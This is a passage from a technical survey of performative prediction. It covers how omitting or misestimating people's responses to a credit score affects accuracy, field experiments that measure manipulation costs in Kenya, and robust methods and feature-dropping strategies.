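For a score with squared error, quadratic costs and no interactions, the cost of an omission has a simple form. Suppose that everyone responds equally and the learner can choose an intercept. It then keeps the weights that are best for the original data and sets the intercept to cancel the rise in scores that it predicts. If the response model omits a feature with weight w and response strength k, scores rise by kw² more than the learner expected, and the excess risk is

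k²w⁴.

Doubling the response strength quadruples this cost, while doubling the weight multiplies it by 16.

Suppose the weights in the earlier creditworthiness score, −0.6 on utilisation and −0.2 on credit lines, are the best for the original data, and the response strengths are 0.5 and 2 respectively. Omitting the response on credit lines reduces accuracy by 0.0064, while omitting the one on utilisation reduces it by 0.0324, about five times as much. But if both weights have the same cap, η_W is four times larger for credit lines, so a lender that used η_W to decide which response to study first would wrongly choose credit lines.

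The Wasserstein bound can overstate the harm because the loss is more sensitive to some features than to others. The slope of the squared error with respect to a feature is twice the prediction error times the weight on that feature, so movement in a feature with a small weight does little harm. The constant L in the bound is the steepest slope in any direction, regardless of which feature moves. If features have no upper limit, squared error has no finite L, so the bound is infinite even when the omission is trivial.

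#### What refitting can repair

If everyone responds equally, the excess risk of k²w⁴ lasts only until the lender refits its intercept on the new data. When only some people respond, refitting the intercept removes only part of the excess risk. In the earlier example, where half of the people respond with strength 1, a learner that omits the response starts with an excess risk of about 0.36, and refitting the intercept lowers it to 0.11. If the learner also keeps retraining the weights, it reaches the stable model, whose excess risk is only about 0.012, so omitting the response reduces accuracy only slightly in the long run.

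In the one-number example, repeated retraining drives the excess risk to zero. Each round sets θ to 1 plus 0.3 times its previous value, so θ goes from 1 to 1.3 to 1.39 and approaches 1.43, which is stable and optimal. The excess risk falls from 0.09 to 0.008 after one round.

#### Distance from the trial models

A constant in the response model can also compensate for an omitted response if the trials resemble the model the learner will deploy. In the one-number example, suppose the learner fits only a constant to z. If the trials cover the range from 0 to 1.5, it deploys θ = 1.225 and the excess risk is 0.020. If they cover only 0 to 0.5, the excess risk is 0.061. If they lie between 1.3 and 1.5, the excess risk is less than 0.0001, because the constant is almost exactly right for models near the optimum.

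How closely a response model resembles the trials can matter more than whether its fitted columns are right. The example is again the score with two independent features, best weights of (1, 1), response strengths of 0.5 and no intercept. The table compares response models by excess error, which is the performative risk minus the irreducible noise.

| Response model | Model chosen | Predicted excess error | True excess error |
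| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No response | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 |
| Omits second weight, independent centred trials | (0.771, 1) | 0.141 | 0.688 |
| Omits second weight, equal weights in every trial | (0.575, 0.880) | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| Correct | (0.682, 0.682) | 0.419 | 0.419 |

With independent trials, the fitted first column is correct, but the omission reduces accuracy by 0.27. With equal weights in every trial, the fitted column is wrong, but the omission reduces accuracy by only 0.08, because the first weight stands in for the missing one and the learner lowers both. The bound again ranks the two cases in the wrong order. If weights can range from −1 to 1, η_W is 0.5 with independent trials and 1 with equal weights.

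This advantage depends on the best model resembling the trials. If the best weights for the original data are (1, −1), the response model fitted to equal-weight trials predicts that the two features' contributions to the score will cancel. The learner therefore deploys (1, −1), and the true excess error is 1.0, no better than if it had ignored the response. With independent trials, the excess error would still be 0.688.

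#### Omissions that cost nothing

Omitting a feature's response loses no accuracy if the feature carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The learner then gives the feature no weight, so nobody has a reason to change it. The omission also loses no accuracy if it raises every model's risk by the same amount, because the ranking of the models stays the same.

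A lender that chooses among a few fixed scores can tolerate more error than one that searches over all possible weights. Suppose it considers three scores, with predicted risks of 0.20, 0.26 and 0.31. If the omission changes no score's risk by more than 0.02, the lender still picks the best one, because the gap of 0.06 between the two lowest predicted risks is more than twice 0.02. When the weights are continuous, no such gap separates the best solution from nearby ones, so even a small omission usually moves the solution a little.

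### Omitting a response or estimating it badly

Including a column in the response model removes the bias but adds sampling error, and with few data the sampling error can be worse. In the one-number example, suppose the learner knows the baseline and estimates the response k by least squares, using n trials spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 with one data point each. The variance of the estimate is 1/(9n). An error of e in k has a cost of about e²/(1 − k)², so estimation has an expected cost of roughly

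1/(9n(1 − k)²),

compared with k² for omission. The two are equal at about 3 data points when k = 0.3, at 14 when k = 0.1, and at 131 when k = 0.03. A small sample therefore favours omitting a weak response, but a strong one is worth estimating almost immediately.

The same comparison works for a whole column. If the column has m entries, the data have variance s² in each entry, and the trial weight has mean zero and variance τ², estimating the column from n data points gives an expected squared error of about ms²/(nτ²). Omitting it gives a squared error of ‖M̃_miss‖². Suppose credit lines respond with a strength of only 0.1, the lender records two features with variance 1, and the trial weights have a standard deviation of 0.5. The two errors are then equal at n = 2/(0.25 × 0.01) = 800 data points.

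A lender with 1,000 applicants per trial passes this point within its first few trials if nothing else changes between them. But if the economy also shifts from one trial to the next, the shift affects every applicant in a trial, and recording more applicants per trial doesn't average it out. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of trials than the number of applicants. Lin and Zrnic suggest that learners could use standard model selection criteria such as AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters, to favour simpler response models.

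The excess-risk bound is not enough to decide whether to add a weight to the response model. Each added weight raises d by one. With n = 1,000, for example, going from d = 20 to d = 21 raises √(d/n) from 0.141 to 0.145. The bound multiplies this small increase by an unspecified constant C, so its effect on the bound is unknown, and the misspecification term greatly overstates the error from small omissions.

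More data can also make a learner too confident in the wrong answer. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* proves a central limit theorem for the plug-in solution, which lets a learner compute confidence intervals. These intervals centre on the optimum of the best-fitting response model, not on the true optimum. In the one-number example, a learner that ignores the response and estimates the baseline from 100 observations gets a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 1.06. The true optimum is 1.43, and more observations only narrow the interval around 1. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) treats such misspecification as inevitable and therefore uses a robust method like the one described earlier.

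### The experiments of Lin and Zrnic

Lin and Zrnic tested plug-in optimisation in two simulations with misspecified response models, repeating each run 10 times. They compared it with two methods that don't model the response. *Derivative-free optimisation* deploys slightly perturbed versions of the current model and uses their losses to estimate which direction lowers the performative risk. *Greedy stochastic gradient descent* updates the model on each new batch of data as if the distribution were fixed, so at best it reaches a stable model.

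The first simulation is a larger version of the one-number example. The model θ has 5 or 10 entries and a length of at most 1, and the loss is ‖z − θ‖². The data follow

z = b + M₁θ + sM₂(θ∘θ) + noise,

where θ∘θ contains the squares of the entries of θ. Lin and Zrnic filled M₁ and M₂ with random numbers and scaled each matrix to have a largest singular value of 1. The learner's response model includes the linear term but not the quadratic one, so s controls the misspecification. This simulation also included performative gradient descent, which estimates numerically how the data change with θ and uses this to follow the gradient of the performative risk.

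The excess risk of the plug-in method quickly approached zero when s = 0. When s > 0, it fell just as quickly but levelled off above zero, as the theory predicts. Greedy gradient descent soon settled at a suboptimal model, and the other two methods improved slowly. Lin and Zrnic attribute the weak results of performative gradient descent to unstable numerical derivatives when θ has more than one entry.

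In the second simulation, people change five features to raise their score, and the cost of a change grows as its size raised to the power 2, 2.5 or 3. The learner minimises a logistic loss with a small penalty on the weights. It always assumes a quadratic cost and fits a single response strength, so its response model is correct only when the exponent is 2. In that case, the plug-in method again quickly reached an excess risk near zero. With the other exponents, it converged to a suboptimal model, while derivative-free optimisation improved slowly and greedy gradient descent settled at a nonzero excess risk. Test accuracy followed similar patterns.

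An appendix repeats the second simulation with real credit records. People can change 11 of the 17 features (their education level and payment patterns) but not the other six. The results were similar, although the plug-in method's accuracy lead over greedy gradient descent was smaller. The description doesn't make clear whether the learner's response model also held the six features fixed. If it didn't, the learner predicted changes in features that nobody could change, which is the opposite mistake from omitting a response.

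None of these simulations omits the response on a manipulable feature. The quadratic term in the first one comes closest to doing so, because the entries of θ∘θ are omitted variables. If a model puts all its weight on one entry, a quadratic term with s = 1 leaves about as much error as omitting one column would. But the error from the quadratic term shrinks much faster as the weights approach zero.

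Assuming the wrong cost exponents is a milder mistake than treating a manipulable feature as fixed. If the weight vector has length 1 and five equal entries, each weight is 0.447. At the response strength used in the simulation, each feature moves by 0.89 under the quadratic cost, 0.80 with exponent 2.5 and 0.77 with exponent 3. The learner can correct much of this difference by fitting a lower response strength. A response model that treated one feature as fixed would miss all of that feature's movement, and no single response strength could correct this without worsening the predictions for the other features.

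The simulations show that a somewhat wrong response model can work better than none, and that more data don't remove the error. They don't show how large an omission can get before the learner does better without a response model.

### Methods that need no response model

A method without a response model can't leave a feature out of it, but it needs many more deployments. According to Miller and colleagues, derivative-free methods need on the order of d²/Δ² samples to reach an excess risk of Δ when the performative risk is convex, where d is now the number of weights. If the constants were 1, a learner with ten weights would need about 12,000 samples to match an omission that raises the risk by 0.09, and over 100 million to match one that raises it by 0.0009. In their credit simulation with a weak response, their two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free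 method hadn't fully converged after a million.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) adapts *bandit algorithms*, which learn by trying options and observing the results, to find good models without requiring convexity. Each deployment yields data as well as a measured risk, so after deploying θ, the learner can compute the loss of any other model θ′ on the same data. The performative risk of θ′ differs from this loss by at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖, which lets the learner rule out many models without deploying them.

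Lin and Zrnic give this algorithm's excess risk as roughly n^(−1/(d+1)). Jagadeesan and colleagues guarantee a slightly slower rate for their final model, n^(−1/(d+2)), but their d can be smaller than the number of weights if few models are close to optimal. With ten weights and all constants set to 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.1 takes 10¹¹ deployments at the first rate and 10¹² at the second. The plug-in method's statistical term, √(d/n), falls to 0.1 after 1,000 deployments. The difference is smaller when the response is weak, because the slow term in the bandit guarantee also shrinks with Lε.

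Knowing which features respond would greatly help the bandit algorithm. With quadratic costs, two models that differ only in their weights on fixed features produce the same data, so deploying either one reveals the performative risk of both. If only three of ten features are manipulable, the learner has to explore three dimensions instead of ten, and n^(−1/5) reaches 0.1 after 100,000 deployments. But a learner that relies on this knowledge could also omit a response, by treating a manipulable feature as fixed.

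The algorithm also needs a value for ε. If a lender overlooks the response on credit lines, it might set ε to 0.5, the strength of the response on utilisation, when the true value is 2. The algorithm's bounds on the risk of untried models would then be too narrow, and it could discard the best model without trying it.

The more recent *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that require even less knowledge of the response, assuming only that the data respond continuously to the model. Its performative excess risk compares a deployed model with the best model for the data that the deployment produced, so a stable model has no excess risk, even when another model would have a much lower performative risk. Bounds of this kind can limit how badly a model fits the population after people respond, but not how much accuracy the learner lost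 by failing to anticipate the response.

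## Finding out which features respond

The most direct way to measure a response is to pay people to change a feature and record how far it moves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated the apps of Kenya's digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. One fraudster gamed such a score by spending months with 30 SIM cards working out the lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers' app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and paid small weekly rewards instead of making loans, which financial regulations prevented.

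The experiment supplies the kind of real-world evidence that Kehrenberg and colleagues found missing, although with rewards at stake instead of loans.

### Paying for one behaviour at a time

Each week, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a payment rule. The reward depended on a single behaviour, except in control weeks, when it didn't depend on phone use. One rule paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers drew the rate at random from six values, two of them negative, so some participants lost money for each call or text.

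The researchers assume quadratic costs. If β lists the payment rates, a person with natural behaviour x moves to

x + γC⁻¹β,

where C is a cost matrix that everyone shares and γ is the person's own skill at gaming. In the notation used so far, C plays the part of H, and this person's response matrix is K = γC⁻¹. The estimation has three steps:

1. Average each person's behaviour over the control weeks to get x.
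2. Choose C so that the gaps between actual and predicted behaviour are uncorrelated with the payment rates. The rates are random, so any remaining correlation means that C is wrong. (This is an instance of the generalised method of moments.) A penalty pulls the estimated responses towards zero.
3. Use the individual differences that remain to estimate how much γ varies between people.

The table gives some of the estimated costs, and the weekly change they imply for an average person who earns one cent per action.

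| Behaviour | Cost (cents per action²) | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Björkegren and colleagues found that texts are easier to change than calls, and that outgoing texts and calls are easier to change than incoming ones. They also found that complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, are harder to change than simple counts.

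These costs are per action, so comparisons between features depend on the units. Measuring a feature in standard deviations divides its response strength by s², where s is its standard deviation. In the table, texts respond about 14 times as strongly as calls. But if the standard deviation of weekly texts were five times that of weekly calls, standardising both would divide this ratio by 25, and calls would become the more manipulable feature.

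The estimates are also less precise than they appear in the table. In a regression on 7,966 person-weeks, one extra cent per text raised the number of texts by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. The evidence that people respond at all is much stronger, since the researchers reject the hypothesis that none of the behaviours changes when people are paid for it (p < 0.001).

Estimates of how paying for one behaviour affected another were mostly too noisy to use. About 5.4% of the estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, roughly what chance alone would produce. The researchers therefore set all the off-diagonal costs to zero, which may have removed some real interactions. For example, paying for missed incoming calls also raised the number of texts sent, perhaps because people texted their contacts to ask for a call.

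Two checks mostly supported the cost model. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, which supports a single γ for each person. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced responded about 9% more than others, but most of the variation was unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming skill found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

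### Paying people to look like someone else

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use looked like that of someone with a given trait, such as being a high earner. For each trait, the researchers built two linear scores, each using at most three behaviours. The standard score came from LASSO, a regression method that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The robust score came from a version of the plug-in method, with the fitted costs as the response model. Some participants saw only the trait and the reward, while others also saw the weights and a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn.

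The standard income score paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust score kept most of the reward for calls (0.542) but cut the deduction for sent texts to 0.107. It also replaced received texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

The next table shows root-mean-square errors across all traits, in dollars. The error is the difference between what a person received based on their score and what they should have received based on their actual trait.

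| | Standard score | Robust score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Weights revealed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Weights revealed, as the cost model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Compared with keeping the standard score secret, revealing it raised the error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while switching to the robust score and revealing that raised it by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust score did about 11% worse when revealed than when kept secret. In squared error, which most of the formulas here use, the increases of 23% and 9.3% become about 51% and 19%.

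An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the two losses at 23% and 8%, the figures people usually quote. They covered only three traits and fewer than 500 person-weeks with revealed weights. The 8% corresponds to $0.31, with a standard error of $0.66. The 2025 version pools eight traits and more than 2,500 such person-weeks, and the difference between the two revealed scores is now statistically significant (p = 0.021).

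For income alone, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.495). Phone use explained only about 2.6% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error by only about five cents. In the 2020 results, most of the robust score's advantage came from the third trait, an index of phone activity. Phone records predict such an index well, and a score that rewards activity is easy to game. So the experiment shows that anticipating the response can help a lot when manipulable features carry most of the information. It is weaker evidence about traits like income, which the phone data barely predicted.

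The cost model predicted the robust score's error well but greatly overstated the damage to the standard score. One possible reason is that the app capped payments at 1,000 shillings, while the cost model assumes every extra action earns more. The robust score puts less weight on easily changed behaviour, so errors in the predicted response affect it less.

When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained variation in γ between people from the cost model, it predicted the scores' errors no better than assuming that nobody responds. This agrees with the formula for linear scores, in which an intercept can cancel a uniform response but not an uneven one. However, the first part of the experiment measured this variation least well. The researchers had to shrink their noisy estimates of γ, and at first they chose an amount of shrinkage that made the robust scores noticeably different from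 the standard ones. They checked this choice against actual behaviour several weeks later and kept it.

### Estimating costs without paid trials

Few lenders could run 16 weeks of randomised payments before launching a score. A cheaper option is to ask people how others would respond. The researchers surveyed research assistants, PhDs, online workers and others about the same phone behaviours. The 2020 version reports a correlation of 0.75 between the surveyed and measured costs and suggests that expert opinion could replace the experiment, but the correlation in the 2025 version is only 0.30.

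The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares surveyed and measured manipulation costs for seven behaviours. The surveyed costs range from 3.8 to 5.9 and the measured costs from 0.035 to 3.5, so respondents missed almost all of the difference between texts and other behaviours. Even so, once the scores were revealed, the predicted error of a robust income score was $3.64 with surveyed costs and $3.59 with measured costs, compared with $3.88 for the standard score. For the intelligence score, using surveyed costs made no useful difference.

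The appendix also covers lenders that see each applicant only once. The researchers kept one randomly chosen week per participant, re-estimated the costs, and repeated this many times. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original costs. But a lender would have only one such sample, not an average over many. A high correlation is also easier to get when the costs span nearly thirteen orders of magnitude, as they do here. The method could not reliably estimate the effect of technical skill, because the estimates had the opposite sign on average and varied enormously between samples.

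#### Matching populations before and after

Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, estimate costs using data from ordinary deployments. Their method compares the population before and after a deployment and looks for a cost function that explains the change, so it doesn't need to follow individuals.

The method assumes that the learner knows what people gain from a better score, and that the cost of moving from z to z′ is a *Bregman divergence*:

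c(z, z′) = ψ(z′) − ψ(z) − ∇ψ(z)ᵀ(z′ − z),

where ψ is an unknown, strictly convex function. With ψ(z) = ½zᵀHz, this is the familiar quadratic cost. Other choices of ψ let the cost of a change depend on where a person starts.

Suppose people gain θᵀz′. A person who starts at z then stops at the z′ that satisfies

∇ψ(z′) − θ = ∇ψ(z).

If the learner applies ∇ψ to everyone's features after deployment and subtracts θ, the result must have the same distribution as ∇ψ applied to the features from before deployment. Bracale and colleagues search for the ψ that brings these two distributions closest together in Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. When several models have been deployed, they match all the transformed datasets at once, and they can do this even without data from before the first deployment.

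In the quadratic case, taking averages gives H(average after − average before) = θ. When costs don't interact, a fall of 0.3 in utilisation under a weight of −0.6 implies a cost of 2, and a fall of 0.4 in credit lines under a weight of −0.2 implies a cost of 0.5. If a feature has no weight and doesn't move, the learner can't determine its cost, because any value would fit.

Estimating the cost function depends heavily on restricting it to Bregman divergences. A finite number of deployments reveals only how a person at z responds to those models, so a completely general cost function is impossible to estimate. In one of the paper's examples, a learner that assumes the wrong cost function does worse than one that predicts zero for everybody.

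Knowing the exact benefit matters less. If the learner's estimate of what a point of score is worth is twice the true value, its estimate of the cost will also be twice the true cost, and the predicted response stays the same. In tests on a credit-scoring dataset, the method could likewise predict the response correctly despite a wrong benefit. The responses were simulated, so the tests can't show that real borrowers have costs of this form.

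I would expect two difficulties with real data.

The method assumes that everyone with the same features responds in the same way, so it leaves out the unexplained differences that mattered so much in Kenya. It also attributes every change in the population to the model. If a recession raises utilisation between the two datasets, the estimated cost includes the recession's effect.

### Comparing features across deployed models

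A simpler check, which tests only whether the learner has omitted a response, is to compare each feature's distribution across the models it has deployed. If the distribution of a feature that the response model treats as fixed differs between deployed models, the response model is incomplete.

Suppose a lender uses two scores whose weights on credit lines differ by 0.2, and shows each score to a separate group of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. With a response strength of 2, the average number of lines differs between the groups by 0.4 standard deviations. The standard error of this difference is about 0.045, so the lender will almost certainly detect it. With a strength of 0.5, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations, and a test at the 5% level detects it only about 60% of the time.

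Comparing whole distributions with W₁ can also catch responses that leave the average unchanged, such as some people raising a feature while others lower it. But W₁ is above zero even between samples from the same distribution, typically about 0.06 standard deviations for two samples of 1,000 from a normal distribution. The lender can estimate how large a distance chance alone produces by repeatedly shuffling which applicants belong to which model and recomputing W₁. If it tests each feature at the 5% level, it will wrongly flag three out of every 60 fixed features on average.

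The check can miss responses when the learner deploys few models. In a location family with shift matrix A, a learner that deploys models θ₀, …, θ_m learns only the products A(θ_k − θ₀). *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, by Songkai Xue and Yuekai Sun, gives an example with nine features, in which the learner deploys the all-zero model and two models with one non-zero weight each. The data don't show how people would respond to the other seven weights. The usual least-squares solution sets those responses to zero, so the learner treats seven features that may respond as fixed.

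When weights are correlated, comparing features across models can show that a feature moves but not which weight moves it. In the earlier example where both weights were equal in every trial, the response model fitted perfectly despite its missing column, so a learner that already attributed the second feature's movement to the first weight would find no error to correct. The four-model design described earlier separates the two effects by varying the weights independently.

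Outside trends can look like responses to a model or hide them. If a lender makes its score stricter every year while the economy improves, no comparison over time can separate the two causes. The lender can solve this by deploying several models at the same time to randomly chosen groups, provided that applicants don't pass on what they learn to other groups. Age is a useful control because applicants can't change it. If the age distribution also differs between models, either the kind of people applying has changed or the groups weren't comparable to begin with.

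Some responses don't change the distribution of any single feature. Resampling, for example, can leave each feature's distribution unchanged while its correlation with the outcome falls sharply. A careful learner therefore also compares how features relate to each other and to outcomes.

Secrecy is perhaps the most dangerous case, because a lender with a secret score might correctly find that no feature responds to it, and then see features respond once the score leaks. In Kenya, participants who didn't know the weights moved in the rewarded direction in only 38.5% of the estimates, compared with 75.4% for those who did.

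### Guarding against responses that remain unknown

A learner that can't measure a response can choose a model that performs tolerably over a range of possible responses. Take a single manipulable feature with variance 1 and a best weight of 1, and suppose that everyone responds with the same strength k, somewhere between 0 and 1. A learner that ignores the response keeps the weight at 1 and has an excess error of k². The robust choice minimises the largest excess error over the range:

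(w − 1)² + max over k of (b + kw²)².

The best intercept is b = −w²/2, which leaves (w − 1)² + w⁴/4. This is the same expression as in the earlier two-feature example, so the best weight is again about 0.771.

| True strength k | Excess error, response ignored | Excess error, robust choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.141 |

Robustness increases the loss by 0.141 if the feature is fixed, and reduces it by 0.859 if the strength is 1. The two choices are equally good at a strength of about 0.27. Robustness isn't worthwhile for a feature that almost certainly doesn't respond.

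#### A ball around the fitted response

For each model θ, Xue and Sun consider every distribution Q whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the predicted distribution is at most ρ, so the learner doesn't have to say which response might be wrong. The KL divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to the predicted density. The robust risk of θ is its largest expected loss over these distributions, and the *distributionally robust performative optimum* is the model with the lowest robust risk.

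Searching over all these distributions sounds impossible, but the robust risk equals

the minimum over t > 0 of t·log E[exp(ℓ(z; θ)/t)] + tρ,

where the expectation uses only the predicted data. The worst distribution multiplies the density of each case by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ/t), so the cases that the model already handles badly become more common. Xue and Sun alternate between improving θ and improving t. Alternatively, the learner can fix α = 1/t and minimise E[exp(αℓ)], where a larger α means more caution.

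In an example from their paper, the loss is θz, and the response model predicts that z is normal with mean 1 + θ and variance 1. The ordinary predicted risk is θ(1 + θ), and the robust risk adds √(2ρ)·|θ|. With ρ = 0.02, this caution moves the best θ from −0.5 to −0.4. If the response model is right, the change raises the risk by 0.01, from −0.25 to −0.24. In the worst case within the ball, it lowers the risk by 0.01, from −0.15 to −0.16. For this loss the two amounts are equal at any small radius, so whether robustness is worthwhile depends entirely on how likely the learner thinks the bad cases are.

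The robust model's excess risk also has a general bound. Let V be the variance of the loss at the true optimum, computed on its predicted data. For small ρ, the true optimum's robust risk exceeds its predicted risk by about √(2ρV), and its predicted risk can exceed its true risk by about the same amount. If the ball contains the true distributions of both the robust model and the true optimum, the robust model's excess risk is therefore at most about 2√(2ρV). Xue and Sun state a smaller bound, √(ρV), but their proof treats the predicted and true risks of the true optimum as equal and omits a factor of √2 that appears in their own example. Even the corrected bound has an advantage over Lin and Zrnic's, because V depends on a single model, while η_W depends on the worst error over all models.

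#### Two tests on credit data

Xue and Sun tested the method on the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues used. In the first test, the learner assumed a response strength of 0.5 on three features, while the true strength could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Larger radii, up to 0.04, made the risk vary less across this range. The worst-case risk fell most when the range of possible strengths was wide.

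The second test is closer to the case where the model omits a feature's response than any of Lin and Zrnic's simulations are. In the nine-feature example above, the learner correctly estimates a strength of 0.5 for two features and treats the other seven as fixed, although their true strength can be anything from −1 to 1. The ordinary plug-in solution had a lower risk than the cautious versions when the seven features were fixed, but the cautious versions had a lower worst-case risk when errors in the response model were moderate or large.

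Half of that range is implausible for borrowers, since a negative strength means applicants change their features to look riskier. The results on classification errors are also hard to attribute to robustness alone. The most cautious version did better than the ordinary one over the whole range, even at strengths close to zero, where the response model was nearly right. Both versions minimised a logistic loss instead of the number of errors, so part of the advantage may come from that mismatch.

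The method needs a value for the radius ρ, and Xue and Sun give two ways to choose it. The first picks the smallest radius that covers, at the resulting model, every response on a list the learner wants to guard against. This helps only if the omitted response is on the list. The second tries several radii on a small calibration dataset from the population of interest. If the radius is too large, the robust model does worse than the ordinary one.

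#### Which movements the ball allows

A KL ball isn't a natural way to describe shifting features because the KL divergence, like the χ² divergence, is generally infinite when a finite set of records shifts. Xue and Sun avoid this when choosing the radius ρ by treating the features as normally distributed. Shifting a single feature by *a* standard deviations then gives a divergence of *a*²/2, so covering a shift of 0.4 standard deviations requires ρ = 0.08.

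They suggest a Wasserstein ball as an extension, and expect the guarantee to depend on how steeply the loss changes with the data. For a linear score with squared error, the effect is easy to derive if the ball limits the root-mean-square distance that people's features move to r. Moving a person's features by δ changes the prediction error by θᵀδ. The largest possible root-mean-square error is therefore

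(the error without movement) + r‖θ‖,

and it occurs when the people whose scores were already too high raise them further, while those with scores that were too low reduce them. This is much more pessimistic than a uniform shift, which an intercept could cancel.

If the learner knows that some features are fixed, it can exclude distributions in which they move. The penalty then becomes r‖θ_S‖, which involves only the weights on the manipulable features. For example, with two independent features of variance 1, best weights of (1, 1), noise variance 1 and r = 0.5, the robust weights are about (0.59, 0.59) if the ball allows both features to move. If only the first can move, they are about (0.42, 1), because there is no reason to reduce the weight on a feature that nobody can change. Either pair raises the mean squared error by a third when nobody responds. If only the first feature moves,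 the worst-case mean squared error is 2.10 for the first pair and 1.87 for the second.

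## Leaving a manipulable feature out of the predictor

A lender that can't predict how applicants will change a feature can remove it from the score. This ends the incentive to change the feature, but the lender also loses the information it provided. When the lender refits the score, the weights on the remaining features change too.

### Where the dropped weight goes

Let S be the set of features that the learner keeps and R the set that it drops. A least-squares fit to the kept features alone has the weights Σ_SS⁻¹E[X_SY], where Σ_SS is their covariance matrix. Since Y = θ*ᵀX + e, and e is uncorrelated with every feature, E[X_SY] = Σ_SSθ*_S + Σ_SRθ*_R, where Σ_SR contains the covariances between kept and dropped features. The new weights are therefore

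θ_S = θ*_S + Σ_SS⁻¹Σ_SRθ*_R.

This is Cochran's formula applied to people's features instead of trial weights. If a kept feature is positively correlated with a dropped one that had a positive weight, the kept feature takes on part of that weight, so people have more reason to manipulate it.

On data that nobody has manipulated, dropping R raises the squared error by

L(S) = θ*_Rᵀ(Σ_RR − Σ_RSΣ_SS⁻¹Σ_SR)θ*_R.

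Kaur and colleagues call this the *predictive loss*. It is small when the kept features can reproduce most of what the dropped ones contributed.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on utilisation and total card debt, with the sign of each feature reversed so that its best weight is 1. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the lender drops utilisation, the weight on card debt rises to 1.8, and the predictive loss is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

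Suppose people can change either feature with strength 0.5, and the predictor keeps its old intercept. Everyone's score rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if the predictor uses both features, and by 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 if it uses card debt alone. In this example, removing a manipulable feature inflates the scores more. Removing it works better if people can't change the feature that takes over its weight.

| Which features people can change | Correlation | Excess error, both kept | Excess error, utilisation dropped |
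| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| Utilisation only | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Utilisation only | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

### A small weight or none

The table compares dropping a feature with leaving its weight alone, but a learner can also reduce the weight. Suppose that

Y = X_c + U and X_s = U + e,

where X_c, U and e are independent and have variance 1. The learner sees X_c, which nobody can change, and X_s, a manipulable and imperfect measure of U. Half of the people respond with strength 8 and the rest not at all, so the response strength has variance 16. The learner refits its intercept, which absorbs the average rise in scores. With a weight of 1 on X_c and w on X_s, the mean squared error is

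(1 − w)² + w² + 16w⁴.

| Weight on X_s | Unpredicted part of U | Measurement error | Uneven response | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½ (best before anyone responds) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 (dropped) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.6875 |

Dropping X_s gives a lower error than keeping the old weight, but a weight of ¼ gives the lowest error, because the derivative of the error, 64w³ + 4w − 2, is zero there. Halving the old weight to ¼ divides the error from the uneven response by 16.

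The same reasoning applies to any feature with information of its own, meaning that it has a nonzero covariance c with the error of the best score that omits it. Giving the feature a small weight w of the same sign as c lowers the squared error by about 2|cw|. With quadratic costs that don't interact, people change the feature in proportion to w, so their scores move in proportion to w², and this movement adds squared error proportional to w⁴. For a small enough w, the reduction is larger than the added error. If the people who respond also differ in their outcomes, there are extra terms, but they are proportional to w² or smaller and can't reverse this conclusion.

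Costs needn't be quadratic either. If the cost of a change grows as its size to the power p, with p above 1, the error from the response is proportional to w^(2p/(p−1)), where the exponent is always greater than 2.

Plain retraining also gives a lower error than dropping the feature in this example. It converges to a weight of about 0.295, with an error of 0.705. More generally, if only X_s responds to the model, a stable model can't have a higher error than a model without X_s. This is because no model has a lower error than the stable one on the data the stable one generates, and a model without X_s has the same error whichever model generates the data.

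#### When no weight is better

The argument holds only if people manipulate the feature less and less as its weight shrinks. If everyone can reach the feature's maximum without effort, any positive weight sends everyone there, and the feature no longer distinguishes anybody. The benefit of keeping the feature also shrinks as manipulation becomes easier. If the variance of the response strength were 1,600 instead of 16, the best weight would be about 0.065 and the error 0.907, not much better than dropping the feature.

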